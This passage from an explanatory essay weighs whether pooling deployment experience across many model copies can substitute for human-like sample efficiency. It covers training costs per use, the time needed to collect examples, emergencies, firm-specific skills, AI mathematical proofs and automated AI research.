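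A developer can also use a few records to generate many more. The LessWrong essay describes work by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write new documents based on related ones it had already seen. Training on these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Such methods would let a fleet collect fewer real cases, but would require more computing for each one.

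The formula also barely covers learning within the context window, where models are far more efficient. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a model can learn a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples, often about as quickly as a person would. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that AI companies answer Patel by arguing that inefficient training hardly matters if models learn quickly within each session. On this view, models already have part of human sample efficiency, and the problem is to retain what they learn across sessions.

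Google researchers have tried this with an experimental design called Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. They taught models to translate two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that relied on its context alone largely lost the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of memory translated almost as well as when it had only one language to learn. But in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that such models probably just forget a little less. Hope also hadn't been shown to pick up new skills in real work.

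### What a skill costs per use

Slow learning is affordable for a skill that enough people need. If 200 experts each spend 500 hours teaching a model one skill, at $100 an hour, the teaching costs $10 million. If a person learns the same skill in 40 hours at $50 an hour, the training costs $2,000, and the person can use the skill 10,000 times in a career.

| | Skill used a billion times | Skill used 50 times |
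|---|---|---|
| People who must learn it | 100,000 | 1 |
| Cost of teaching people, per use | $0.20 | $40 |
| Cost of teaching the model, per use | $0.01 | $200,000 |

Teaching the model costs 5,000 times as much as teaching one person, but for the common skill its training is 20 times cheaper per use. For the rare skill, training is prohibitively expensive, at about $200,000 per use. Making the model a thousand times more efficient would cut that to $200, but would save less than a cent per use on the common skill.

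This weakens Patel's argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training separate skills into models would make no sense if a human-like learner were close. If using the model instead of a person saves $20 each time, the company recovers the $10 million after 500,000 uses. For a skill that customers use a million times a day, that takes half a day. A company might reasonably pay for such training even if it expected a much better learner within a year, so its spending is weak evidence of when it expects one.

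Fleet learning can also be cheaper than hiring experts, because customers provide the cases in the course of their work. The cost comes instead from the mistakes the copies make while they learn. For example, a thousand misposted rebates at $50 each would cost $50,000.

### How long the examples take to arrive

Let k now be the number of examples a model needs to learn a task, instead of a ratio to a person's experience. If the fleet does V tasks a day and a share p of them are the task in question, it collects enough examples after

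T = k ÷ (pV) days.

The table assumes a billion tasks a day, fewer than the messages ChatGPT received each day in 2025.

| Task's share of all work | Cases a day | Time if the model needs 1,000 examples | Time if it needs five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 1 day | 7 minutes |
| One in a billion | 1 | 1,000 days | 5 days |
| One in 100 billion | 0.01 | 274 years | 500 days |

These times hold only if every case leaves a usable record. If only one in 20 does, the one-in-a-billion task takes the slow learner 55 years.

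In practice, the copies also can't use the lesson until the next release. If releases come every ten weeks, a model that needs 1,000 examples will collect them between two releases as long as the task comes up at least 14 times a day, or once in every 70 million tasks. For more common tasks, a model that needed fewer examples would rarely get the lesson into an earlier release.

In the earlier model of common and rare cases, cases rarer than that make up roughly 0.01% of all work if the tail of rare cases is short and 3% if it is long. At 3%, someone who handles 20 cases a day would meet one every day or two. Needing only five examples would reduce the 3% to about 1%. Better sample efficiency therefore helps a fleet less than one might expect, because the rarest cases hardly ever occur anywhere.

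Sample efficiency makes a much bigger difference for tasks found only inside one firm. Suppose such a task comes up ten times a month. If the developer signs up other firms and doubles the fleet, it still gets only ten examples a month, because the new firms never do that task. A model that needs 1,000 examples would take more than eight years to learn it, while one that needs five would take about two weeks.

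### Office work, emergencies and one-firm skills

Patel accepts that common office tasks suit slow learners. Much of what accountants and analysts do is the same across firms, and AI companies' revenue suggests that customers value it highly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought in 2025 that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his view that models still trailed people given only three hours for a programming task, mainly because the models were poor agents or got confused. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks without learning individually, which supports Greenblatt's point.

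A job combines common tasks with rare ones. A fleet could learn nearly everything an accountant does in a week and still need a person for unusual cases. Patel says that software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet on more demand for them in 2028 than in 2026. But the LessWrong essay argues that even if models stayed a hundred times less efficient at learning than people, employers could automate many jobs quickly, because each extra copy costs only the computing to run it. People would keep the work that changes faster than anyone can train a model for it, or that is too rare to justify the cost of training.

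Emergencies are the hardest case for pooling. If a certain kind of chemical leak happens once a year worldwide, a fleet would need 1,000 years to see 1,000 of them. Even if such leaks were common, nobody would want the copies to learn by mishandling them, since 1,000 mistakes at $1 million each would cost $1 billion.

Models can prepare for emergencies in simulators, as people do. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, including scenes from a model that generates matching camera and lidar data. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of a game and practices inside it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. Byrnes objects that practice inside a model should still count when researchers compare AI with people. This objection matters less for a fleet, because only the real cases are scarce.

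Simulation is weaker where rewards are rare, as they are in emergencies. In the detective game Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points and the human about 70,000. Sutton and Javed go further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in their interview with Sequoia Capital, in line with their big world hypothesis. That seems too strong for a known kind of chemical leak, which engineers can model quite well. But neither the fleet nor the plant's staff has examples of a kind of accident nobody has imagined. Both have to work out what is happening from general knowledge and what they can see, so the model's abilities within a single session matter more than how many examples its training needed.

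Pooling cannot replace sample efficiency for skills that only one firm needs and that don't fit into notes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) contrasts these with skills that a whole occupation shares. If 1,000 people in the same occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, a developer would have about 300 years of experience to train on. For a skill specific to one role, a model would have to shadow the one person who does it, like an apprentice, and a model that needed 1,000 examples would be of little use.

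### Original research

In 2026 AI proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which suggests that discovery may not need fast learners, even though nobody can provide 1,000 examples of a result that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed.

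These proofs are strong evidence that new results don't require human-like sample efficiency. Mathematicians who had tried for decades to find them learned far more from each paper than the models did, but the models found them first. The models' general skill at proofs, which was enormously expensive to train, carried over to problems whose solutions weren't in their training data.

The proofs also count against a narrow reading of Byrnes's worry that mistakes compound when no software checks each step of a discovery. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof a day before anyone had a version that a computer could check, so the search didn't depend on formal checking throughout. But even a long proof is a much shorter chain than many generations of models that each learn from the last one's conclusions.

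Mathematics is unusually well suited to systems that need many examples, because a developer can generate practice problems and test many of the answers automatically. Computing power, rather than the number of customers, therefore limits V in the formula. A chemistry group that runs one experiment a week, by contrast, gets about 50 results a year and would need 20 years to collect 1,000. A hundred groups that studied the same reaction and shared everything could do it in about ten weeks, but many would rather keep their failures private. Pooling could help a great deal in such fields, but a new question that only one laboratory can study still requires learning from a few results.

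### Who thinks slow learners are enough

Few people on either side claim that pooling alone is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems," according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Both are optimistic about making models learn continually, not about managing without continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, comes closer to the view that models can manage without it. He expects simply scaling up today's systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

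Amodei told Patel that models get worse in long contexts partly because developers train them on shorter ones. More training might fix this, but Patel sees a reason for doubt. He argues that if skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, skill at office tasks is unlikely to carry over to building a company from nothing. The 2026 proofs show that training can carry over further than Patel feared, but they show this only from one kind of mathematics to another.

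Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle. In their November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that poor generalization could help explain why models do so well on tests but less well in real use. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* also includes his remark that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing it uses. If he is right about generalization, a fleet needs separate examples for many tasks that a person would treat as one, so each task has a smaller p and takes longer to learn.

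Patel has moved toward combining the two kinds of learning. He imagines that by the end of 2027, a model could work alongside someone for a week, learning quickly in its context. The user would then give the week a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, training would copy what the model had learned into the shared weights, and the next version could attempt slightly less familiar work. Pooling would then spread lessons that each copy had already learned efficiently. The scheme's weak point is that users may approve work that failed, as the airline customers did when they thanked agents that had failed.

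Byrnes is the most skeptical that today's models can close the gap by gathering more experience. He points out that brains differ from these models in many ways besides size, including how they learn continually and plan. He guesses that with the right algorithm, one consumer graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, based mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. The LessWrong essay estimates that training would need at least a thousand times more computing than that, since most known ways to save data use more computing. This disagreement matters less for fleets, because a developer with a data center could use either kind of learner.

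### AI researchers and a better learner

Slow learners might also develop the more sample-efficient AI that replaces them. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. AI research is well suited to fleet learning. A company owns the records of its own research, so the contracts that keep a bank's files out of training don't apply. Its copies also do a lot of this work, and many experiments give a result within hours or days.

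Kokotajlo made this argument to Patel in 2025. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, roughly four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated programming to speed up the search for better algorithms. Zvi notes that in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, developers retrain models every week and then every day, with a growing share of the experience coming from real work. Later the same year, a more elegant method replaces this retraining. Fleet learning would then be a temporary step toward individual learning.

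The evidence that AI is speeding up research has grown. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says he expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. In July, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found AI's contributions to research hard to measure, partly because people mostly report successes. By November, METR had seen some of Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

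Progress can speed up without better sample efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and text collections from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better text cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better models cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The study measured computing rather than the amount of data, but it suggests that human researchers have improved the data more than the learner.

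Forethought argues that automated researchers could still find a learning method as efficient as people's, and that it would work outside the data center. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images and robots. Researchers could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep what carries over.

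Forethought also expects slow learning to hinder progress. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of articles and programs, not from the original paper. If a model invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from, so it may be worse than a human researcher at using its own invention. It could write that material itself, but doing so takes computing and time. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that models can already work with an idea they have just invented, at least long enough to finish a proof. Building years of research on such an idea is harder. Forethought would be surprised if slow learning and the difficulty of producing better-than-human training data more than doubled the time such rapid progress takes.

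After that, Forethought guesses, AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year. This depends on firms letting AI see the work. Forethought thinks firms could charge a high price for their data or keep the resulting model to themselves, as some contracts already allow. If AI needed only five examples, keeping the model private would be much more attractive, since a firm could supply the examples alone and would have less reason to share data with the fleet.
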